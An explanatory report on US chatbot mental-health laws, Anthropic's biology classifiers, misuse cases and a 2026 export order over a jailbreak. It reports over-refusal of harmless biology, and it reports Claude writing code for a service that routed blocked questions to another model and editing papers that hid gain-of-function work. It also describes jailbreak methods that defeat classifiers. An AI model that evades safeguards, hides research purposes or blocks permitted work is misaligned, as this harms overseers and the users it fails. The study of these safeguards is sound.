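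## American state rules on therapy and suicide in chatbot conversations

Several American states now regulate therapy and talk of suicide in chatbot conversations. Both consist of ordinary sentences whose meaning depends on what came before, so they are harder to judge than an intimate image, which a regulator can often assess from the picture alone. Illinois forbids companies to offer therapy through AI. California requires a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, and Colorado will do the same from 1 January 2027. *AI Regulation is Moving from Models to Moments* (Whiteford, a law firm, 2026) argues that state AI laws increasingly apply at the moment when a system interacts with a person, so one model can come under several of them.

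### Illinois forbids the service

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Under the act, therapy means services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. They must also approve any treatment plan it drafts.

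The ban plainly covers an app sold as an AI therapist. Its effect on a general assistant is less certain. The word "improve" could describe a great deal of comforting conversation, but the act exempts publicly available self-help and educational materials that do not claim to be therapy. A provider such as OpenAI would argue that it never offers therapy, only an assistant that answers questions. That is probably the better reading, although advice written for one person about her own troubles does not clearly count as "materials".

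### California and Colorado require a response

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers "companion chatbots". The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines these as systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a general assistant that remembers its users and talks with them about their lives seems to meet it, even if its maker sells it as a work tool. The law excludes productivity and customer service bots only if they have no other use. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also warns in *California Companion Chatbot Bill* that the statute may affect chatbots not designed for purely social use.

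An operator may let such a chatbot engage with users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service, such as a hotline, if the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. These requirements apply to users of every age. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

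Colorado's HB 26-1263 reaches general assistants more directly. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), it covers AI systems that are open to the public and primarily simulate human conversation, whether or not they are meant for companionship. Seyfarth, another law firm, reads it as aimed at general-purpose consumer chatbots. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), as the House amended it in April, exempted shopping assistants and tools for businesses, among others. A Colorado General Assembly *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* added an exemption for certain features inside other software, provided their makers did not design them for emotional companionship.

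In Colorado, a user's prompt about suicidal thoughts or self-harm will trigger the protocol, which must refer the user to a crisis service. The House text also called for escalation when the signs are severe or repeated. A separate provision forbids operators to state that a chatbot's output comes from a licensed health, legal or mental health professional, or is equivalent to that professional's service. The bill as introduced would also have forbidden them to imply it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) would focus the test on what a reasonable user believes, so a user could still ask a chatbot to play a doctor in a story.

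### Why a duty to respond means checking every conversation

A company can obey most of a ban like Illinois's without reading users' messages. It can avoid building a therapy product, keep the word "therapist" out of its advertising and train the model not to claim to be licensed. An inspector can check much of this by using the app.

A duty to respond applies once a user writes something that triggers it. The operator cannot know in advance which users will do so, so it has to check everyone's messages, either with a separate classifier or by training the model itself to detect such messages. The check must also take earlier messages into account. "I've finally sorted everything out" is good news from someone moving house, but it may be a warning from someone who wrote an hour earlier about wanting to die. Connecticut's bill SB 5, as *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) described it in May, would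 explicitly require operators to have protocols for detecting signs of suicide risk, self-harm or imminent violence.

This checking reduces privacy, but its mistakes can be fairly harmless. If a novelist asks about a character's suicide and gets a hotline number, she loses a few seconds. A false positive does more harm if the operator's protocol ends the conversation, because a grieving person may then get no answer.

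### How well chatbots recognize suicidal users

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly 1.2 million people. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million by mistake, so about one flag in eight would be right. A company can send a hotline number to all 9 million people, but it could hardly have counsellors review their conversations every week.

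OpenAI also used an automated grader to test its models' replies in more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated GPT-5 met the company's standard in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. The failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9%, since OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations. But OpenAI set the standard itself, and the clinicians it asked to judge responses in its mental health tests agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

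An independent study by Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, published in *Psychiatric Services* in 2025, tested whether chatbots distinguish levels of suicide risk. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels, according to how likely an answer was to help someone harm themselves. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly and never the very-high-risk ones, but the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the intermediate levels. A classifier that recognizes only the clearest cases would satisfy a simple reading of California's trigger, "expresses suicidal ideation", but would miss many people whom a clinician would worry about.

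The RAND study used single questions, and long conversations are harder to handle safely. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on, so a model might give a hotline number at the first mention of suicide but violate those safeguards many messages later. By October it reported over 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations. The following month, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and clinicians at Stanford published tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in which testers posed as teenagers. The chatbots responded better to explicit single messages than to warning signs scattered through a longer exchange. The companies have since replaced the models in all these tests.

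Detection is also useless if no one acts on it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in their suit against OpenAI that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no one intervened. If that is right, the protocol failed even though the classifier worked. Unlike a ban on therapy, a duty to respond can address this kind of failure.

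### From sleep advice to therapy

Suppose a woman tells a general assistant that she wakes at three every morning. It suggests a regular bedtime and less coffee. She replies that it began when her mother died in the spring. The assistant says it is sorry and asks what goes through her mind at night. She says she keeps thinking she should have been at the hospital. The assistant teaches her a breathing exercise, then suggests writing the thought down with the evidence for and against it, a standard technique in cognitive behavioural therapy. The next evening it asks how the exercise went and adjusts it.

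The sleep advice is not therapy on any sensible reading. The condolences resemble offering empathy in response to distress, which Illinois lists as "therapeutic communication". But that definition applies only in a clinical or professional setting, and the act uses it to limit what licensed therapists may delegate. A Chicago therapist who gave clients this assistant for this conversation would therefore break the law, while OpenAI probably would not by offering the same conversation to everyone.

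Colorado's General Assembly tried to make a finer distinction in a second statute, *House Bill 26-1195*, which the governor approved in June 2026. It separates general wellness guidance from addressing "a specific mental, emotional, or behavioral health concern". By that test, the conversation moves from the first to the second when the assistant turns from sleep in general to this woman's guilt. But the statute also exempts breathing exercises, journaling, goal setting and progress tracking, which cover nearly everything the assistant did. The exemption applies as long as the tool does not diagnose or treat a disorder and clearly discloses that it is no substitute for clinical care.

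If the line has to depend on content, it probably belongs at the second evening, when the assistant is following one person's problem over time and revising a plan for it. This can't be detected from any single message. A classifier that read only the latest message would label it a self-help exercise, and one strict enough to stop the exchange would also deny a great many people ordinary comfort.

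Other rules are much easier to apply to the same conversation. If the assistant had called itself a licensed grief counsellor, that sentence alone would show a breach in Colorado. If the woman wrote that she sometimes hoped not to wake up, an operator covered by California's statute should treat this as suicidal ideation and refer her to a crisis service, whether or not the previous hour had been therapy.

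### Penalties and the suits against OpenAI

Illinois's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each. California relies partly on private suits, in which a person injured by a violation can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

Colorado's duties have not yet taken effect. The House text set a penalty of $5,000 and counted each unlawful output as a separate violation. Healthier Colorado (2026), which campaigned for the law, puts the penalty at $20,000 per violation, which matches the general maximum in the state's consumer protection act.

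California and Colorado will also collect annual reports starting in July 2027. California's must include the number of crisis referrals in the previous year, which is hard to interpret because a low count could mean that few users were at risk or that the classifier missed most of those who were. Colorado's attorney general can require any further metrics needed to judge whether the safeguards work, under a provision quoted in the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Figures on missed cases would be the most useful of these.

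In the largest state action so far, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own state courts on 14 October 2026. They sued under general consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*) rather than any of the statutes above. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They claim that the company broke the law by misleading consumers about the product's safety and failing to adequately disclose known risks.

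OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. The company wants rules for the whole industry.

Florida had sued OpenAI on similar grounds in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by contradicting a statement on OpenAI's parental controls page: "Not so." It also cites LinkedIn advertisements that promised parents "always-on teen safety protections", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Earlier that year, Kentucky had sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described that complaint as a template other states could adapt.

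A court can decide a deception claim by using advertisements and internal documents to compare what the company told the public with what it knew. It does not have to decide when comfort becomes therapy. But a company can comply by promising less, without changing the conversations. The eight states therefore ask for more than honest advertising. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT operates, as well as penalties and damages. A judge who ordered such changes would face the same detection problems as the legislators in California and Colorado.

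### People who have no therapist

The main objection to a ban like Illinois's is that many people who turn to a chatbot can't see a therapist when they need one, because they can't afford it, the waiting list is months long, or it is the middle of the night. There is some evidence that purpose-built tools can help them. In a trial that Dartmouth researchers published in 2025, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or were put on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users who had depression. However, staff monitored the conversations for safety, and the trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist.

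Supporters of the ban reply that bad treatment can be worse than none. In *Rep. Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (Illinois House Democrats, 2025), the state representative compares AI therapy to a diagnosis of stomach pain by someone pretending to be a doctor. Healthier Colorado cites a national study in *JAMA Network Open* that found millions of young Americans had asked generative AI for mental health advice, and more than 40% were never directed to professional help or crisis resources. Many of them may not have needed a referral, so the figure is a better argument for a duty to respond than for a ban.

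Hernandez's comparison is persuasive against an app falsely presented as a clinician, but less so against a tool that is accurately labelled and supported by trial results. The Illinois act has no exception for such a tool. Colorado's psychotherapy statute exempts services authorized by the federal Food and Drug Administration only if they do not diagnose or treat mental disorders, which excludes the most useful ones. A state could instead ban false claims of a licence, require crisis referrals from every public chatbot and allow a therapy product onto the market once it had passed a trial. That would protect people from false clinicians without removing the only help some of them have.

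## Help with making pathogens and the classifiers that block it

Developers of general models try to stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon, mostly under rules the developers set themselves. California's SB 53 covers expert-level help with such a weapon, but it lets each developer decide which requests to block. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described in some detail how it uses classifiers to block these requests. The classifiers now take little computing power to run and are hard to defeat on the questions they were built for. They work much less well when a scientist asks for help with research that could lead to either a vaccine or a weapon.

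### From a written rule to a classifier

Anthropic defines the restricted operation in what it calls a constitution, a set of plain-language rules for what a classifier should block and allow. When the company introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025, it gave the example that a model may provide a recipe for mustard but not for mustard gas.

A classifier has to learn from examples, but few genuine requests for weapons exist, so developers have a language model write the examples. For each category in the constitution, the model writes requests and answers that are either allowed or prohibited. Developers then make more examples by translating these, rewording them and disguising them with known jailbreaks. Each example already has a label because it was generated from a particular rule. Developers train a smaller language model on the labelled examples until it can predict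 the label of new text, then set the score above which it blocks.

The main advantage of this method is speed. If a rule is too broad, the developer can rewrite it, generate new examples and retrain the classifier within weeks. But the classifier learns from the examples and never applies the rule directly. If the examples omit a kind of harmless question, such as a nurse asking about an infection, the classifier may block it even though the constitution allows it.

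### The 2025 system and its successor

The 2025 version used one classifier for the request and another for the answer. It refused 0.38% of real customers' requests and needed 23% more computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all at Anthropic, say in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these refusals and the added computation limited its practical use. They also found new ways around it. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through a long harmless text, or get the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless without the question, which the answer classifier did not see.

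Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The gap between the two results suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

The January 2026 system reads each answer together with the request. Using a capable classifier to read everything this way took 50% more computing than the older design, so the researchers split the work into two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, which uses the numbers Claude computes internally as it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. This takes almost no extra computing because Claude has already produced the numbers. The probe also averages its score over neighbouring words so that one odd word does not trigger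 it.

About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go to the second stage, a classifier built from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system blocks the exchange if the final score passes a threshold. Many false alarms from the probe are tolerable, because a high probe score leads only to a second check. Using both the probe and the classifier also catches attacks that one of them alone would miss, since they tend to make different mistakes.

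The researchers tried the system in a shadow deployment, which means that it scored real conversations without interfering in them. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026 it flagged 0.05% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared it with three other designs:

| Design | Extra computation (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
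| One classifier reading both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in computation. The new design explains less of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% than it seems to, because the older design already refused only 0.073% in this comparison. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs it replaced. The 0.05% is a share of all traffic, most of which is unrelated to biology, so the rate for biologists could be far higher.

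### What the attack tests measured

The tests looked for universal jailbreaks, which Cunningham and colleagues define as strategies that consistently defeat a model's safeguards on most of the target questions in a subject. These jailbreaks are especially dangerous because making a weapon takes many steps, and a universal jailbreak lets someone keep asking follow-up questions without finding a new trick each time.

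Anthropic offered testers bounties for getting answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An automated grader counted an answer as harmful if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack that succeeded on all eight questions.

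The researchers conclude that nobody found a universal jailbreak, but that conclusion depends on requiring a jailbreak to get all eight answers. The one vulnerability got six, which is already "most", so it arguably meets their own definition of a universal jailbreak.

One success is also too few to show that the final system is more robust than the older one. At the older system's rate of 13 in 695,000, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts. If attempts are independent, they would still have had roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none, so luck could explain this encouraging result.

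The history of the two-stage design without the probe is a better reason for caution. Bounty hunters found no attack on it that answered all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty program then found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. When bounty hunters find nothing, that therefore shows that an attack is difficult for the people who tried, and a government laboratory could spend far more than 1,736 hours trying.

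The tests also leave out two things that matter for regulation. They do not measure whether a half-detailed answer would help anyone build a weapon. And because the eight questions were chosen to be clearly forbidden, the tests do not measure how well the classifier handles research with both good and bad uses.

Besides classifiers, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists other protections for the company's more capable models, including searches for widely available universal jailbreaks, controls against theft of the weights, and manual checks on users who are exempt from the classifiers.

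### Fable 5 and the safety margin

Until 2026, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, mainly to keep novices from making known ones. The company decided this was no longer enough for Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* cites both concern about malicious users with substantial resources and the models' growing ability to do real scientific work. In one test, the models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialized protein models without having been trained for the task.

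Fable 5 therefore launched with almost all biology blocked. The system sent most biology and chemistry questions to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them, and told the user that it had switched. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a fallback, including those triggered by the blocks on hacking and on attempts to copy the model's abilities.

Anthropic knew that many of the blocked questions were harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) divides biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual use, very likely harmless and clearly harmless. A cautious classifier blocks the first two groups and, as a safety margin, some of the third. A classifier cannot place every request exactly, so without this margin, a dangerous request that looked slightly safer than it was would get through.

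A simple calculation shows how wide a margin can be justified. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the damage from answering a harmful request, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when the expected damage from answering exceeds the expected cost of blocking:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

This is true whenever p is greater than B / (B + H). Suppose answering one harmful request does 10,000 times as much damage as blocking one harmless request. Then the developer should block anything with more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, even though nearly every request it blocks will be innocent. A fallback makes B smaller, because the user still gets an answer, so it justifies blocking requests that are even less likely to be harmful. Nobody can measure H for a biological weapon, so a developer can justify blocking the whole subject by assuming a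 large enough H.

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. The company had spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from outside experts, and had retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and give doctors more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

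After an 85% fall, about 15 of every 100 biology requests that used to trigger a fallback still did. The figure does not show how many of those 15 were harmless. Anthropic says the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no rate for harmful requests that now get through. Without that rate, an outsider cannot tell how much of the fall came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more permissive one.

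### The same question on different models

The requests that are blocked also depend on the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 answers biology questions under older, narrower safeguards because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects. Opus 5.5, a more capable successor to Opus 5, has classifiers similar to Fable 5's. If a toxicologist asks Opus 5.5 a dual-use question, the system passes the question to Opus 5, which may answer it in full.

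Anthropic defines the operation by subject, but applies the broad version of the rule only to models it considers good enough at the operation to be dangerous, so the rule also depends on the model. That seems sensible, since a weak answer to a virologist's question adds little to what a library offers. But the list of restricted models has to grow as cheaper models improve, and somebody has to test each new model before deciding which rule applies.

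Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that the classifiers read files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's messages, so a fallback can result from something the user never typed. A medical student who uploads a textbook chapter for a summary could trigger one because of a single passage on toxins. If the student switches back to Fable 5 in the same conversation, the passage is still there and may trigger another.

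### Complaints from researchers and the developer's reply

*Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, published by pharmaphorum, describes a quick backlash from AI researchers when they learned that biology and chemistry questions went to an older model. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, objected that the safeguards ruled out any question about biology. The timing made this worse. Anthropic's launch announcement had promoted drug design that ran about ten times faster with Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, but a biologist who paid for Fable 5 could not use it for that work.

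Anthropic replied that it had expected the frustration. It said the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier, and that one misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This is a fair answer for programmers and lawyers, who got the model sooner, but less satisfying for biologists, who gained little from the early launch. To discourage organized attempts to probe the safeguards, Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything. Researchers therefore pay even when the classifier blocks such a request by mistake, though Anthropic says false positives are rarer in biology than in some of its other blocked categories.

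Anthropic's longer-term answer is trusted access through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved organizations access to Claude models with fewer restrictions on biology. According to R&D World, Anthropic developed the program with the US government and first offered it by invitation to selected US organizations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that life scientists can now apply for the newest version, and that approved users must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

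Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so the difference between their scores gives some idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On a test of general scientific research by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. Most scientific computing is apparently unaffected. But for protein design, the kind of work for which biologists need access, Anthropic lists only the Mythos score, 85.1%.

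The program is for organizations, so a retired virologist working alone may not qualify. Anyone who doesn't qualify keeps the weaker model. That is a smaller loss than a refusal, but it may matter more as the gap between the models grows.

Outsiders have also objected that Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. *Review of the CB risk determination* points out that the company gave outside reviewers early access to Mythos 5.1 to assess other dangers, but has disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological ones. The estimate of danger determines how much biology to block. If it is too high, thousands of researchers needlessly lose a useful tool, and if it is too low, the classifier is too narrow. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs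 to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for such risks. At the time, American developers consulted federal officials voluntarily.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also uses two-stage checks for biology. It introduced them in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as highly capable in the subject. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides which category of biological risk the answer belongs to and whether the user may see it. Cunningham and colleagues contrast OpenAI's first stage with their own, which looks for signs of an attack rather than a topic.

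Detecting a topic is easier than detecting danger, so OpenAI's first step should miss fewer dangerous conversations. But it also sends harmless ones, such as biology students' homework questions, to the slower model, so the system costs more to run as more biologists use it. Anthropic's probe escalates fewer harmless conversations, but it may fail to escalate a dangerous one that does not look like an attack.

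OpenAI also announced a special access program for life scientists in August 2025, alongside GPT-5, that offered vetted customers in fields such as biodefence a less restricted version of the model. Google reported the same month that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to reach an early warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and said it had added protections as a result. Google has published less than Anthropic or OpenAI about how often its filters block harmless biology, which makes its safeguards hard to compare with theirs.

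The differences between companies matter because users can switch. In May 2026, Anthropic found a reselling service that sent biology questions to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude seemed likely to refuse them, and to Claude otherwise. The service had an automated test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. Claude had written much of the code for this because the developer described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

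### Five cases with no clear intent

That service appears in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, which describes five cases of research that could have supported biological weapons. None of the cases involved Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and did not claim that any of them meant harm.

The classifiers worked as intended on two projects. One was a grant application for gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus. Such research gives an organism a new or stronger property. The biology classifier blocked every exchange about the application. Anthropic investigated further because of the kind of research and because it was to happen at a military research institute, and uncovered the reselling service, which served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts,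 but the operator was back within days. The research also continued, and Claude helped edit later papers that described the changes to the virus as losses of function instead of gains.

The other project was about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but safeguards blocked this work on stronger models, leaving only two weak ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these two mainly provided clerical help with data analysis and planning. This case is probably the best evidence that a block can reduce harm even when it does not stop a determined user.

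Claude gave much more help with the remaining projects. For a customer of another reseller, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The classifier allowed it because the proposal was explicitly about making a virus weaker, but knowing which genes protect a virus is equally useful to someone who wants to keep them. Opus 5 also answers the biology questions that Fable 5 is not allowed to answer, so this fallback protects the public only to the extent that Opus 5 is less capable.

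Two other researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes such as new painkillers. The classifier did not block most of this work. Anthropic says it intended this, because it built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. One of the researchers asked Claude to keep the identities of some toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports for a national research program. The researcher could have been hiding a weapons project or protecting unpublished results.

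Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the New York Times that the company did not know whether the virus research at the military institute "was meant to be weaponised". In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz also quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication. Weber called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, which goes beyond both the published evidence and what Anthropic itself claimed.

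Even an honest answer from the scientist might not reveal that the work is for a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons program. It employed thousands of researchers who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive work, and so would have passed a perfect lie detector test.

Anthropic therefore looked at the circumstances, including military links, false locations and attempts to hide the purpose of the work. But a false location is weak evidence of a weapons program, because any scientist in a country where Anthropic does not offer its service has to disguise their location to use Claude, whatever they study. Anthropic could not judge the biology in either toxin case, so it banned the accounts for breaking its regional rules, which it could prove.

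In a wider search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Banning all 35 would have stopped mostly harmless work, but a rule that required proof of intent would probably have banned none.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier in this area cannot allow the benefits while preventing the harm, and that the most advanced biological abilities are safe to offer only through trusted access. The argument is convincing for the narrow range of research where the same answer could be used for good or harm. But verification would not have resolved the hardest of these cases, because working scientists with real institutions and grants would pass most checks unless the verifier also judged their governments.

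### Screening orders for DNA

Making a virus or toxin from a design usually requires genetic material, which many laboratories buy from companies that make DNA to order. A supplier can compare each ordered sequence with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins and, if it finds a match, ask who the customer is and why they need it. This check does not depend on which AI model, if any, helped with the design.

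*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, argues that such physical checks become more important as digital safeguards get easier to remove. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Claude's coding agent to retrain an openly available biological model whose developers had left certain viruses out of its training data. This took a weekend in March 2026 and cost about $760, and Claude never refused. The retrained model was somewhat better at predicting the genetic sequences of the omitted viruses, but its improvement on viruses it had not seen in retraining was not statistically significant. The researchers chose this task because better models for it were already public, so their work would not add to the real danger. They recommend mandatory screening of DNA orders in addition to classifiers and trusted access.

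The legal basis for screening has been weak. Members of an industry consortium have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the US government published a framework that required researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen, but it did not bind suppliers whose customers had other funding. An executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require American suppliers to screen orders. Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025.

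Voluntary screening also has practical gaps. In an FBI-approved test, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. A customer can also split an order among several companies so that none sees the whole. Some laboratories own machines that make short pieces of DNA, so they do not need to order them.

AI creates a further gap, because screening software looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. Bettelheim and Owens report a warning from researchers at several universities that AI models can design sequences to evade it. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked different but the proteins might still work. Screening tools missed many of them. After their makers updated them, the tools caught about 97% of the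 versions most likely to work. The researchers did this on computers and made none of the proteins. Like the designer of a printed gun, the designer of a biological weapon can change how the product looks to a detector as long as it still functions.

Screening would also do little to stop some of the scientists in Anthropic's report. The bird flu researcher's data suggested the group probably already had physical samples of the virus, and a state laboratory can make its own DNA or order it under a respectable name. Screening is more useful against a small group without a laboratory, including one that uses an open-weight model with no classifier.

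## Finding and exploiting software flaws, and the 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. Finding vulnerabilities is dual use because both defenders and attackers need to find flaws, whether to fix them or to exploit them. In June 2026, concern about this operation led the US government to restrict access to two entire models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government lifted the restriction 18 days later, after Anthropic trained a new classifier for the behaviour that caused the concern.

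### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that redirected most hacking requests and most biology questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The Trump administration had reportedly tried and failed to stop the release, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

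On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, in which the model stopped answering at 9:59 pm.

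Even a passport check at sign-up would not have solved the problem, because many people reach a model through another company's software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that businesses might have to trace which foreign employees used the models indirectly, for instance through a coding tool.

The order was poorly suited to addressing concerns about hacking, because it covered a Canadian who wanted help with an essay but not an American criminal who wanted to hack into a bank.

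### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares Anthropic's account with the government's, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly issued the order as a last resort.

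Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. The company said it had received only verbal evidence from the government, and that the report it believed the order was based on showed Fable 5 finding a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

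After the dispute was over, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the model had in one case also written code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. The statement of 12 June did not mention this code. Anthropic tried to get the same demonstration from eight other models, and all eight produced it, including the company's small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

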